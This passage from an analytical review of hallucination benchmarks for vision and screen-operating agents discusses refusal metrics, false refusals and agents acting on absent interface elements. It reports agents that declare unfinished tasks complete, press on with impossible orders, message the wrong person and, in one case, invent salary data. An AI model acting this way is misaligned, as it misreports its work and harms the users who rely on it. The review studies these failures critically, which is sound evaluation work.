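The first part, pmF₁, measures how well the model locates objects that are present. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well it separates images that contain the target from images that don't:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of present targets that the model reports, and FN is the number it misses. FP is the number of absent targets that it reports, and TN is the number it leaves out. Suppose a test has 50 present and 50 absent targets, and the model reports 45 of the present ones and 10 of the absent ones. MCC is then (45 × 40 − 10 × 5) / √(55 × 50 × 50 × 45), or 0.70. If pmF₁ is 0.66, the combined score is about 46. A model that reports every target has an MCC of 0 by convention, so its combined score is zero however well it draws its boxes. On POPE, answering yes to every question gives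 an F1 of 66.7 percent.

Models with similar results on COCO can differ widely on SA-Co. LLMDet-L, an open-vocabulary detector, has an average precision of 55.6 on COCO, close to SAM 3's 56.4, but its cgF₁ for boxes on SA-Co is 6.8, compared with 55.7 for SAM 3. On the same measure, people score 74.0 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general vision-language model, scores 14.4. Phrases naming absent objects explain only part of these differences, because SA-Co also has far more unusual categories than COCO. The MCC, which measures only how accurately objects are judged present or absent, is 0.82 for SAM 3 and 0.94 for people.

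By contrast, absent categories made little difference to average precision. SAM 3's score on COCO rose only from 56.4 to 58.8 when Carion and colleagues left them out.

Vision-language models that write bounding boxes as text can do much worse. In the surgical test described earlier, LLaVA-1.5's answers amount to a 100 percent false-positive rate for absent instruments.

A single wrong detail can also leave a description with no match. For example, "the man in the red hat" has no target in a photograph that shows only a man in a blue hat. The classic test of such descriptions, which are called referring expressions, has no cases like this. Carion and colleagues credit Plummer and colleagues with introducing phrase detection in 2020. In this task, a model must decide whether a phrase applies to the image and, if so, where.

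The natural score for descriptions without a target is the share for which the model draws no box:

no-target accuracy = descriptions with no box / all descriptions without a target

If a model draws no box for 30 of 40 such descriptions, its no-target accuracy is 75 percent. A model that never draws a box would score 100 percent, so this score means little without the accuracy on descriptions that have a target. A box drawn for "the man in the blue hat" is an existence hallucination, like the security lock icon.

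### How recent models perform

Recent models still invent objects. In Zhou and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, the existence hallucination rate was 14.0 percent for GPT-5, 16.0 percent for GPT-5.1, 14.5 percent for GPT-5.2, 23.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a lower rate than all of them, at 9.5 percent.

Small differences between these figures mean little. All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 test cases. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 may therefore differ by only four answers. The automatic score matched human judgments only 74 percent of the time across all types of hallucination, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it can penalise Gemini's longer answers.

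For newer models, the closest evidence is Luo and colleagues' test of photographs edited to have a missing part. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol noticed the absence only about half the time. These photographs are harder than most of POPE's.

Broader tests show that visual perception remains a weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues gave models questions that are easy for people. The best models solved at least 99.3 percent of the groups of related questions in at least one of four tries, but none solved more than 92.4 percent in all four. Visual perception errors caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped little on visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) used 2,876 questions on skills such as reading text and tracking objects, and also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that are easy for people.

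The 73 percent is a share of wrong answers, and it covers every kind of perception error, including misreading a word or overlooking a cup, not just inventing objects. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for a different set of visual puzzles, based on 8,573 failures by 24 models. The two most common causes were missing a decisive visual cue, at 21 percent, and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role, at 20 percent.

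## Testing for absent targets on a screen

Researchers test whether a model invents screen elements by asking it to locate something the screen doesn't show. They then check whether it refuses, meaning it answers that the element is missing. The result depends on which absent elements they ask for, how they word the request and which answers they count as refusals. UI-TARS-7B, a model specialised for operating screens, refuses 41 percent of requests for absent targets on the GUI-HalluBench benchmark and none on VenusBench-GD.

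### GUI-HalluBench

Zhang and colleagues started with about 5,000 screens from phones, websites and desktop programs. They took the English screens from existing datasets and collected the Chinese ones themselves from popular apps in areas such as transport, healthcare and dining. To list each screen's contents, they used Grounding DINO to find the icons, a text-recognition program to read the text, and a vision-language model to check the labels. Human annotators then corrected the remaining mistakes.

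Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Max) then judged whether each screen suited a test of confusion or fabrication, and each suggested a target. The "Security Lock" icon mentioned earlier was one of three suggestions for its screen, along with "Dark Mode" and "Battery Saver". An annotator chose the best suggestion without knowing which model had made it, and three more annotators checked the result. A label stayed only if all three agreed, which they did 96.7 percent of the time. Half of the benchmark's 2,000 cases are in English and half in Chinese.

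For the 60 percent or so with an absent target, the score is the rejection rate:

rejection rate = absent targets that the model refuses to locate / all absent targets

For the rest, which test for confusion, the score is localization accuracy, the share of targets that the model locates correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well most of the models parse a screen. A selection of their results, in percent:

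| Model | Type | Parsing average | Localization accuracy, English | Rejection rate, English | Rejection rate, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (Project Mariner) | General | 41.6 | 50.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o (with grounding) | General | 20.2 | 47.2 | 69.4 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 58.1 | 62.2 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| Claude Computer Use | General | 37.7 | 48.1 | 66.7 | 65.9 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | Specialised | 55.4 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.7 |
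| JEDI-7B | Specialised | 35.1 | 63.3 | 43.5 | 39.1 |
| UI-TARS-7B | Specialised | 26.7 | 50.8 | 41.1 | 38.1 |
| CogAgent-9B | Specialised | 38.4 | 43.4 | 33.6 | 36.4 |
| SeeClick | Specialised | none | 38.3 | 25.1 | 22.8 |

A model that locates elements well may still fail to refuse when the target is absent. JEDI-7B locates English targets about as well as Qwen3-VL-8B, but it gives coordinates for 56.5 percent of absent targets, compared with 32.2 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

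The order of the top four models means little, because with roughly 600 absent targets in each language, chance could move a rejection rate by almost four percentage points either way. Three of the four also belong to the model families that suggested the targets, which may have helped them. Claude suggested none of the targets and scores nearly as well, so any advantage is probably small.

Some of the paper's summary figures contain mistakes. It lists an overall average of 39.1 percent for UGround-7B, another specialised model, but the four scores behind that figure average 45.5. A breakdown by platform ranks phones as the hardest, but Qwen3-VL-8B's scores for phones, desktops and websites are identical to its parsing average, English localization accuracy and English rejection rate in the table above. This looks like a copying error, so the platform comparison is not reliable.

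### Do models that parse well invent less?

Zhang and colleagues argue that models invent targets because they parse screens poorly. Their evidence is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' average parsing scores and their average hallucination scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Half of that hallucination average measures confusion, though. The correlation between parsing and the rejection rate alone is 0.51 in English and 0.68 in Chinese. Recalculating these figures from the main results shows that they include two models that Zhang and colleagues had trained further on both parsing and absent targets. Both scores rose after that training, which strengthens the correlation.

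Excluding those two leaves eleven models with both scores. The overall correlation falls to 0.80, and the correlation with the rate of rejecting absent targets falls to 0.33 in English and 0.46 in Chinese. With eleven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.62 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so only the overall correlation is significant.

The explanation also fits individual models poorly. Only 4.3 percent of the elements that GPT-4o lists on English screens match real ones, yet it has the second-highest English rejection rate. CogAgent-9B and Claude parse screens about equally well, but Claude rejects twice as many absent targets.

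A third factor, narrow training, could affect both scores. A model trained mainly to return coordinates may be bad at listing elements and at refusing because it has become less able to give other kinds of answer. Zhang and colleagues reported no parsing scores for three specialised models because narrow training had limited the models' ability to follow instructions. A stronger test would improve one model's parsing, leave its training on refusals unchanged, and measure whether it then refused more requests for absent targets.

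### VenusBench-GD

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) created absent targets for *VenusBench-GD* by taking valid instructions and changing a detail, such as the element's position, text, appearance or type, until nothing on the screen matched. For example, "Find the blue circular icon in the upper left corner" became a request for one in the upper right. The benchmark has 900 such cases out of 6,166, drawn from 97 applications and websites.

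These targets often closely resemble something on the screen. If a request gets a detail wrong about a blue circular icon in the upper left corner, a helpful person might point to the icon and mention the mistake, but the benchmark accepts only a refusal. Zhou, Huang and colleagues describe a request for text in the upper right corner when it was in the upper left. Models commonly pointed to the upper right anyway or chose a different object. GUI-HalluBench's absent targets, such as a "Bus Ticket" icon, are more often missing altogether.

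The prompt asks for the centre of the target as [x,y] and adds that the output should be [-1,-1] if the task is infeasible. An answer counts as a refusal only if it follows the prescribed format exactly. The table compares refusals with the average for the three basic tasks, in which the target is present and the model has to find it by its type or text, its position or its appearance. All figures are percentages:

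| Model | Type | Basic tasks, English | Refusal, English | Refusal, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 75.83 | 78.11 | 67.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 76.96 | 63.78 | 55.00 |
| GPT-4o | General | 6.62 | 43.00 | 33.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 10.84 | 40.67 | 35.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | General | 79.10 | 25.56 | 25.11 |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | Specialised | 83.12 | 51.33 | 43.33 |
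| JEDI-7B | Specialised | 54.78 | 11.00 | 6.55 |
| GTA1-32B | Specialised | 78.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Holo1.5-72B | Specialised | 85.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People refused about 96 percent of the time, about 18 percentage points more often than the best model. Thirteen of the 18 specialised models scored exactly zero in English, including Holo1.5-72B, which has the highest average on the basic tasks. The exception among the specialised models, UI-Venus-Ground-72B, comes from the same team at the Chinese company Ant Group that built the benchmark.

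Refusal cases strongly affect the overall ranking. UI-Venus-Ground-72B scores 70.23 percent overall and Holo1.5-72B scores 62.91. Without the refusal cases, Holo1.5-72B is slightly ahead, at 73.7 percent against 73.5.

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B refuses less than half as often as the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, and the older Qwen2.5-VL-72B does better than both, so neither a model's size nor how new it is explains the results.

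### What a score of zero means

Even a model that is poor at detecting what is on a screen should correctly reject a few of 900 absent targets. A score of exactly zero suggests that something else prevents it from refusing, such as never having learned to output anything but the coordinates of a real point. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also followed each model's recommended prompt format, so the option to refuse may have taken different forms for different models.

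Several models took both tests, and their English results are very different:

| Model | Rejection rate on GUI-HalluBench (%) | Refusal on VenusBench-GD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 41.1 | 0.00 |
| Aguvis-7B | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| UGround-7B | 38.0 | 0.00 |
| CogAgent-9B | 33.6 | 0.00 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 34.7 | 5.44 |
| JEDI-7B | 43.5 | 11.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.8 | 63.78 |

GUI-HalluBench's printed prompt allows only coordinates, while VenusBench-GD's explains how to refuse, so the prompts alone would lead us to expect the opposite pattern. But GUI-HalluBench scores refusals more generously. A program looks for phrases such as "no such icon" or "not found", and a judge model decides unclear cases. The answer "I can't see that icon here" would count as a refusal on GUI-HalluBench, but it would fail on VenusBench-GD unless the prompt had prescribed that phrase.

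The absent targets differ too, and it may be easier for a model to detect that a calendar has no "Bus Ticket" icon than that a blue icon is in the wrong corner. The comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of scoring. But if GUI-HalluBench's figures are right, the zeros on VenusBench-GD don't mean that these models never detect when something is missing.

Refusing on GUI-HalluBench means disobeying the prompt, so the rejection rate partly measures how readily a model disobeys. If two models were equally good at detecting that an icon is absent, the one that follows instructions more strictly would score lower. Some of the paper's illustrations use a milder request, "Please provide the bounding box", which leaves room for a refusal.

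### Refusal and false refusal

GPT-4o's results on VenusBench-GD are also hard to interpret. It refuses 43.00 percent of absent targets but correctly locates only 4.53 percent of elements in the simplest task, which identifies them by type or text. It could get the same refusal score either because it can tell whether an element is present but is bad at writing coordinates, or because it refuses often whether or not the element is there.

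To tell these apart, a test has to report false refusals as well. A false refusal is an answer that the element is missing when it is in fact present. The refusal rate is calculated in the same way as GUI-HalluBench's rejection rate, and the false refusal rate is its counterpart for present targets:

false refusal rate = present targets refused / all present targets

Suppose we test four models on 80 present and 20 absent targets. The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), described earlier, for their refusals.

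| Model | Absent targets refused | Present targets refused | Present targets located correctly | Refusal rate (%) | False refusal rate (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Never refuses | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Refuses selectively | 15 | 4 | 60 | 75 | 5 | 75 | 0.71 |
| Refuses too readily | 15 | 40 | 32 | 75 | 50 | 47 | 0.20 |

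On absent targets alone, the model that always refuses gets a perfect score, and the last two models score equally well. But the model that refuses too readily rejects half of all valid requests. Overall accuracy is also inadequate by itself. The model that never refuses invents a location for every absent target, yet it scores 64 percent because most targets are present.

When absent targets are rare, most of a model's refusals can be wrong even if its false refusal rate is low. Suppose the selective model receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them for absent elements. At the same rates, it correctly refuses 15 of those 20 and wrongly refuses 49 of the other 980, or 5 percent. More than three-quarters of its refusals would then be wrong.

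GUI-HalluBench and VenusBench-GD both include targets that are on the screen, and both count a false refusal as a failure to locate the target. Their scores don't separate these refusals from clicks in the wrong place, so neither benchmark shows how often a model refuses valid requests.

### OSWorld-G and the wording of the question

An earlier benchmark, OSWorld-G, provided the data for measuring both rates. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) took the benchmark's 564 cases from desktop screens recorded while agents worked on tasks. In 54 cases the instruction is impossible to follow, such as "Click to open the Firefox browser" when Firefox doesn't appear anywhere on the screen.

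Eight of the 13 models that Xie and colleagues tested refused none of the 54 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 21 (38.9 percent), Seed1.5-VL refused 10, and OS-Atlas-7B and both JEDI models refused 4 each. Xie and colleagues' own model, JEDI, rarely refused even though its training data included over 2.6 million mismatched instructions and screens. With so few cases, each one changes a model's refusal rate by almost two percentage points, and Gemini's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 52 percent.

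Gemini did much better when it only had to decide whether the task was possible. In *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Korean company Samsung SDS gave it the same screens and instructions but asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the screen had a suitable place to carry out the instruction. They tried several prompts and also enlarged the screenshots. The counts below are calculated from their percentages:

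| Request to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Refusal rate (%) | False refusal rate (%) | Correct refusals (of 54) | False refusals (of 510) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the target (Xie and colleagues' result) | 38.9 | not reported | 21 | not reported |
| Answer yes or no | 68.5 | 6.3 | 37 | 32 |
| Give reasons, then answer | 72.2 | 9.9 | 39 | 50 |
| Give reasons, then answer by fixed rules | 68.5 | 3.3 | 37 | 17 |
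| Give reasons, then answer, image enlarged 2× | 78.0 | 5.3 | 42 | 27 |
| Give reasons, then answer, image enlarged 3× | 74.1 | 6.9 | 40 | 35 |

Separating the decision from the search for coordinates raised the refusal rate by about 30 percentage points, although other differences between the two studies' set-ups may have contributed. Both studies tested the same model, so much of the low original score probably reflects how the researchers prompted it.

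Asking Gemini for reasons made it more likely to refuse in general. It caught two more impossible instructions than with the plain question but wrongly refused about 18 more valid ones, so more than half of its refusals were wrong. Under the fixed rules, Gemini had to answer "yes" if it saw even a tiny sign that the instruction could be carried out. It then made about two-thirds fewer false refusals than with free reasoning, and only two fewer correct ones. Kwak and colleagues chose this version for their system because it was the least likely to frustrate users.

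Doubling the screenshot's size, by contrast, raised correct refusals from 39 to 42 and cut false refusals from about 50 to 27. Greater caution alone would have increased both kinds of refusal, so this result suggests that some of the errors came from not seeing the screen clearly. The evidence is mostly the drop in false refusals, since three extra correct refusals could be chance.

### Results from 2026

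Newer specialised models can refuse far more often than the ones that scored zero. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *LookAgain*, trained versions of Qwen3-VL to inspect a close-up of their own guess before accepting or rejecting it. Their results cover two of the benchmarks, with present and absent targets separate (in percent):

| Model | OSWorld-G, present | OSWorld-G, absent | VenusBench-GD, present | VenusBench-GD, absent |
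|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.7 | not reported | 62.3 | 57.3 |
| LookAgain-8B | 74.7 | 57.4 | 69.7 | 70.6 |
| LookAgain-32B | 78.4 | 50.0 | 71.3 | 69.6 |
| GTA1-32B | 72.1 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 0.0 |

LookAgain-8B improved on both present and absent targets, so its higher refusal rate does not simply come from refusing everything more often. The larger version refused four fewer of OSWorld-G's 54 impossible instructions, a difference too small to mean much.

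The missing refusal score for Qwen3-VL-8B is apparently zero. If the model located 56.7 percent of the 510 present targets and got no credit for the 54 absent ones, its overall score would be 56.7 × 510 / 564 = 51.3 percent, which matches the score in the paper. The same model scores 57.3 percent for refusals on the other benchmark. A difference in prompts or scoring is a more likely reason for the gap than an inability to notice missing elements.

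The test set-up affects scores even on a single benchmark. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score on VenusBench-GD was 62.34 percent in the original paper and 61.5 percent in Zhang, Meng and colleagues' test, but 55.1 percent in the *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Differences of a few points between models from separate papers may therefore come from the test set-up.

*LookAgain* also gives an indirect measure of false refusals. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, every target is present, so every refusal is false. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answered in a single step scored 55.7 percent after training without refusals and 47.6 percent after training with them. Zhang, Meng and colleagues attribute the drop to wrongly refusing valid requests. A test with only absent targets would not have shown this drop.

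The highest scores on VenusBench-GD come from the Ant Group team's own newer models. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists UI-Venus-2-27B at 80.1 percent overall, ahead of the general models Qwen 3.7 Plus (75.2), Seed 2.1 Pro (73.9) and Kimi-K2.6 (73.1). These figures combine present and absent targets. Because 900 of the 6,166 cases require a refusal, a model that never refuses can score at most 85.4 percent, and to reach 80.1 it would have to locate 93.8 percent of the present targets. Holo1.5-72B located 73.7 percent of them, so UI-Venus-2-27B very probably refuses many absent targets. Its overall score doesn't show how many, or how often it refuses an element that is on the screen.

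## When an agent acts on an element that is not there

In a grounding test, a made-up location counts as one wrong answer. During a task, the agent clicks on that location and has to choose its next step based on the resulting screen. If it assumes the click worked, one invented element can lead to several more mistakes.

### From one click to the next

When an agent uses an identifier that is not in the accessibility tree, nothing on the page changes, but when it gives coordinates, it clicks whatever is at that point. In an example from *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent tried to open a phone's Tasks app but gave the coordinates of the camera icon and opened the camera instead. The Tasks app was real, but clicking an invented icon could also activate something the agent did not intend.

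Some clicks are harder to undo than one that opens a camera. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a position paper, warns that agents treat a "Confirm Delete" button the same way as a "Next" button.

*MIRAGE-Bench* documents a sequence in which nothing happened at all. The agent was looking for an order dated 19 April 2023 in the order history of a test web shop:

1. It reasoned that the order was not on the first page and clicked element 1492 to go to page 2. The page had no element 1492.
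2. It reasoned that the order should be on page 1 after all, and clicked 1492 to go back.
3. It decided again that the order was not on page 1, and clicked 1492 to reach page 2.
4. It clicked 1492 once more, this time to check page 1.

The agent reasons as if it were moving back and forth between two pages, although its clicks could not have taken it anywhere. Each step makes sense only if the previous click worked.

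In another response to the same situation, the agent noticed its clicks had done nothing and tried element 1488. In a third, it also switched to 1488 but still believed it was on page 2. If 1488 is the real page link, the agent in the first response may have miscopied an identifier instead of inventing a link, though the consequences are the same.

### Freezing the agent before the decision

Full runs are hard to compare, because two agents that start the same task may soon face different screens. Zhang, Sun and colleagues avoid this by testing single decisions. They ran agents on tasks from existing benchmarks and looked for steps where the input contained enough evidence to make the right choice. They then saved the model's full input at that step, which consisted of the instruction, the history and the observation. Each model they test gets this saved input and produces only the next step.

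Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judges the agent's reasoning and action. When the goal cannot be reached, it scores the step as follows:

- **2:** the agent recognises the problem and reports it or stops.
- **1:** the agent keeps looking, for example by scrolling, without reporting that anything is missing.
- **0:** the agent carries on as if the task were possible.

The hallucination rate is the share of steps that score 0. As the judge, o4-mini gave the same score as people in 75.6 percent of 160 test cases. On hallucinated actions alone, o4-mini matched people's scores 78.9 percent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them 89.5 percent of the time. A different judge could therefore change the rates noticeably.

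The agents in these tests read text rather than images. On websites, office software and desktops, they observe the interface through an accessibility tree, and even pop-ups appear as extra entries in it. Some of the tested models, such as Llama 3.3, can't take images, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues leave multimodal tests to future work.

### Goals that cannot be reached

The impossible tasks come from three existing benchmarks. The paper's detailed examples are from WorkArena, a benchmark built on business software. Its designers typically made a task impossible by adding a field with a random two-word name to an otherwise normal task. One task was to sort a list of incidents by "Company eye", a column that did not exist. An agent using GPT-4o selected the real "Company" column instead. As in the security lock example, the agent used a similar element in place of the one the user requested.

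In another task, the agent had to sort a catalogue by "Heavy shoulder". It clicked element a265 with the comment "Assuming 'a265' is the bid", where "bid" means the element's identifier. This is a clearer case of invention. The semantic prior can hardly explain it, because nobody would expect a catalogue to have a "Heavy shoulder" column. The other explanation, that text-only agents treat whatever the instruction mentions as if it existed, fits better.

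The table shows how often models hallucinated in this setting and across the whole benchmark. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also report an average score on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes it possible to calculate how often the models kept looking or reported the problem. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Hallucinated, unreachable goal | Kept looking | Reported the problem | Hallucinated, all settings |
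|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.0 | 33 | 2 | 43.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.1 | 16 | 21 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 33 | 8 | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.7 | 41 | 13 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2 | 47 | 12 | 30.8 |

All five models hallucinated more often here than across the benchmark as a whole. Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated much less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also reported the missing element less often because it kept looking in almost half the cases. A single frozen step can't show whether it would have stopped looking and reported the missing element a few steps later.

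These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/140, which suggests samples of about 140 cases, small enough that chance could move a figure by around eight percentage points either way. In three further runs that sampled GPT-4o's answers at random, its average rate was 50.2 percent instead of 59.3.

Besides missing buttons and columns, the setting covers goals that are unreachable because a product or order doesn't exist, or because the agent lacks permission. In one case, the task was to order six MacBooks with a configuration option that the shop didn't offer. The agent skipped the impossible part, set the quantity and clicked the real "Order Now" button. Such behaviour counts as a hallucination even though the agent didn't invent an element. The printed judging prompt for this setting contains the goal, the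 agent's reasoning and its action, but not the page itself. The rates therefore measure how often agents carry on with an impossible task, not how often they invent an element.

### Why test impossible tasks?

False success is easier to detect when a task is impossible. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), a study of software repositories, points out that such a task has no valid solution, so any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut.

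The test is fair only if the agent has a way to report the problem. WorkArena's agents could report that a task was infeasible or send the user a message, unlike grounding models that can return only coordinates. Other tests give the agent a fixed phrase to use. A prompt in OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information*, published in January 2025 for its computer-using agent, tells the agent not to ask the user questions but lets it answer "N/A" if a task is impossible. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) instructs Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write "[INFEASIBLE]" for impossible tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a real desktop computer.

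Whether a task is impossible can also depend on the agent's tools. According to a prompt in *CURA* (2026), an agent that can write code and use the internet can complete most of the supposedly infeasible tasks in some way. Under the prompt, these solutions count as workarounds, not genuine success, because the test measures whether the specified application can do the job. For example, an agent that used a script to export a file because the program has no export button would fail such a test without having invented anything.

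A broader tendency to keep pursuing a task may contribute to these failures. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes this tendency in agents that operate whole desktops and calls it "blind goal-directedness". In UC Riverside's account of the study (2026), the researcher Shayegani says the agents are "very focused on finishing the task", even when the task is unsafe or contradictory. An agent with this tendency would be more likely to click something than to report that the right button is missing.

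### Noticing that nothing happened

*MIRAGE-Bench* separately tests whether agents notice that an action had no effect. Zhang, Sun and colleagues selected steps where an agent switched to another person's chat, then replaced the resulting screen with the previous one so that the switch appeared to have failed. The chat links were real, but the agent saw an unchanged screen, as it would after clicking an invented link.

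GPT-4o hallucinated in 38.5 percent of cases in this setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 39.0 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 26.9 percent. Most often, the agent continued as if the switch had worked. In one example, an agent announced that it should now be in a chat with Huang Jie and wrote a message to him in the chat that was still open. The agent described earlier sent a password to the wrong person in the same way. Some agents noticed the problem but responded badly. One could not navigate the chat program, so it decided to make up the job roles and salaries it was supposed to ask for.

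In another setting, agents had already repeated the same useless action several times. GPT-4o still hallucinated in 34.5 percent of these cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 22.7 percent, usually by repeating the action again.

Newer models also misjudge what they have achieved. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 519 tasks, each run once on a normal website and once with a realistic complication, such as a network error or a decoy. The agents read web pages as text and used models that included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The complications lowered the agents' success rates by 22.9 percentage points on average, compared with 10.0 points for people on their first attempt.

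In 75 percent of the agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. One type of complication made the website report success without saving anything. To complete these tasks, agents had to check the saved data again before stopping, and they failed 70 percent of them.

This result shows that agents often finish without checking. It doesn't show how often they overlook a click that did nothing, because a false "Saved" message is more misleading than an empty patch of screen. Agents that saw only screenshots failed differently. In 57 percent of their failures, they never declared the task finished, and some repeated an action without making progress, like the agent that kept clicking 1492.

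*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* recommends taking a new screenshot after every action, comparing it with the expected result, and looking for the cause if the two don't match. This would catch a click on empty space, provided the agent had expected a visible change.

### How often screen-reading agents hallucinate

HalluClear evaluates agents that work from screenshots. Jin and colleagues first tested possible judge models on the cases the annotators had labelled. They then used three of these models: Gemini 3 Flash, which was best at choosing an acceptable label, and two that were much less accurate.

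They gave three agents the same pool of queries, chosen because agents tend to get them wrong. Each judge classified every answer, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that it assigned to any of the eight types. The rates before any extra training, in percent:

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash (accuracy 81.4%) | Seed-1.8 (68.8%) | Qwen3-VL-Plus (60.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.54 | 56.55 | 56.70 |
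| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.46 | 39.02 | 41.77 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.27 | 38.53 | 40.17 |

The judges' hallucination rates are nearly the same for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but differ by 15 percentage points for GUI-Owl-7B. With Gemini as the judge, GUI-Owl's rate is far higher than UI-TARS's, but with Seed the two rates are almost the same. Gemini's figures deserve the most weight because it was the most accurate judge.

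The rates of 41 to 58 percent come from deliberately error-prone queries, so they don't measure how often these agents hallucinate in ordinary steps. They also cover all types of hallucination, from invented elements to ignored instructions. Jin and colleagues show the breakdown by type only in a chart and don't state a percentage for element existence. They report that Qwen2.5-VL's perception errors were mostly about relations, such as wrong positions, while UI-TARS stood out for ignoring instructions, so element existence was probably not the most common type for either. The judges also name only the first hallucination they find in an answer, so an invented element that follows another error could be missing from the chart.

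A different classification shows how invented elements can disappear into broader categories. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, sorted the failures of GPT-5.4-mini into four overlapping types. On OSWorld, a model judge found these types at the following rates:

| Failure type | Rate (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | 82.6 | Assuming that a failed action succeeded |
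| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1 | Believing that a dialog is open when it isn't |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1 | Not opening the menu that contains the right command |
| Grounding error | 27.5 | Aiming at the right target but missing it |

An agent that clicks "OK" in a dialog that never opened has invented a button, but Choi and colleagues would classify the error as a visual state misunderstanding. They don't report how much of the 73.1 percent consists of such cases.

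The high rate of hidden operation blindness also matters for invented elements. A command inside a closed menu is absent from the screenshot, but the task is still possible. An agent that reported every missing element as a failure would give up on these tasks when it should open the menu and look.

Screenshots also leave out information an agent needs to diagnose a failed click. *Tactile* (2026) notes that they usually don't show whether a control is enabled or can respond to an action. If a click on a grey button does nothing, the agent may have misjudged what the button is, how to operate it or whether the click worked.

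### When the screenshot and the text disagree

Some agents receive both a screenshot and a text description of the screen, and the description is often wrong. In a collection of Android screens that people had checked, 10.6 percent of the description entries had no valid visual counterpart, and 37.4 percent of the screens had at least one such "ghost" entry. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite these figures and test what models do when the screenshot and the description conflict.

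One test used real web pages with a single label changed in the text. In the main example, a highlighted control is labeled "Reservations" in the screenshot but "Budget Truck" in the edited text. Given only the screenshot, the seven models read such labels correctly 85 to 93 percent of the time. When they also received the edited text, they switched to the false label in 30 to 75 percent of the cases they had read correctly. On a comparable sample, people who saw both sources followed the text only 3 percent of the time.

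Text in the model's input can therefore outweigh an image, as the semantic prior can. In one model, blanking out the false label in that text made the answer match the screenshot again in 63 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for blanking out the same amount of random text.

Ghost entries, which list elements that are not on the screen, directly test whether a model can tell that an element is absent. Two people confirmed that 114 listed elements were absent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 99 percent of them as visible, InternVL3-8B 94 percent and OS-Atlas-7B 75 percent. The text caused most of these errors. When the models correctly judged from the screenshot alone that an element was absent, adding the text changed their answer to "visible" in 98, 93 and 63 percent of cases, respectively. The larger Qwen3-VL-30B reported only 19 percent of the ghosts as visible, but it followed false text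 labels more often than most of the other models.

The text listed these elements, so the models did not make them up from nothing. A model could reasonably treat a listed element as part of the page, even if it were a button below the visible area. But the question was whether the element was visible, and the screenshot showed that it was not.

The conflict affects clicks as well as answers. When the researchers swapped a target's label in the text, agents that chose elements from the text list clicked the wrong one in more than 90 percent of cases. Two models trained to give coordinates, UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, followed the false text at most 7 percent of the time. But when the researchers added an element to the text that was not on the screen, Qwen2.5-VL acted on it in 84 percent of cases even when giving coordinates, and OS-Atlas did so every time.

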